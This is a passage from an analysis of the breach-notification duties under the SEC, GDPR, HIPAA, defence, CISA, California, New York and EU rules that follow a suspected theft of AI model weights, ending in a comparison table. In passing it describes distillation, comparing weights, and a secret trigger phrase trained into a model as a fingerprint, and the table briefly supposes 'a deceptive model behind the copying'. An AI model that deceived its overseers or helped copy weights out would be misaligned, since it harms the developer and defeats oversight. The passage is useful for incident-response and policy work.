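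The developer also has to keep its reports consistent. If it tells the Pentagon on 5 November that copying may have occurred, it can hardly tell investors a week later that its weights are safe. The Pentagon report is confidential, but it records what the developer knew and when, which was the central issue in the SEC's 2024 settlements.

### If a rival releases a similar model

Suppose that in January 2027 a foreign competitor releases a model that answers many questions nearly as the developer's model does. The similarity is far from proof of the theft, though employees take it as such. The competitor may have copied the model's abilities by querying it, which is called distillation. Some resemblance is also likely anyway, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods.

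Suppose the chance of seeing such a model is 50% if the theft was real and 40% if it was not. The first figure is not much higher because an intelligence agency would probably keep the weights to itself. The release raises the chance of theft only from 30% to about 35%, which doesn't change the answer under any of the rules.

Better evidence would come from features that are hard to copy by querying the model. If the competitor publishes its weights, the developer can compare them with its own. A copied model keeps long stretches of nearly identical weights even after some further training, whereas a model trained on another's answers has different weights throughout. The developer might also have trained its model to give an odd response to a secret phrase that no customer has ever used. If the competitor's model gave the same response, a theft would be very likely, and the developer would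 have to revisit every decision it made in November.

### The result under each rule

The dates apply if the developer discovers the access on 2 November, makes its estimate on 5 November and, for the SEC rule, judges the incident material on 12 November.

| Rule | Triggered at 30%? | Deadline | Recipient | New evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Probably, once the developer judges the incident material | 18 November | The public | An innocent explanation for most of the traffic, lowering the chance of theft to about 2% |
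| GDPR, notice to the authority | Unclear; 30% for theft is too low, but 60% for access might be enough | 8 November, if aware on 5 November | Data protection authority | Proof that an outsider opened the files (yes), or that the model cannot reproduce personal data (no) |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | Probably not | Without undue delay | People affected | Private user conversations in the weights or on the server |
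| HIPAA, as a borrowed test | The law does not apply; its presumption would require notice | 1 January 2027 under HIPAA's own limit | Government would suit weights better than the public | Records showing that no usable copy left the server |
| Defence clause | Yes | 5 November | The Pentagon | Proof that the server held no covered information |
| 2022 critical infrastructure law | Not yet in effect | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | CISA | A final rule that covers the developer, and stronger evidence of a substantial loss of confidentiality |
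| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | A death or injury resulting from the theft, or a deceptive model behind the copying |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, and not in effect until 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination | Office in the Department of Financial Services | A death or injury resulting from the theft |
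| EU code of practice, for signatories | Arguably | 10 November, if aware on 5 November | European Commission and national authorities | A matching secret response in a rival's model (yes), or an innocent explanation for the traffic (no) |
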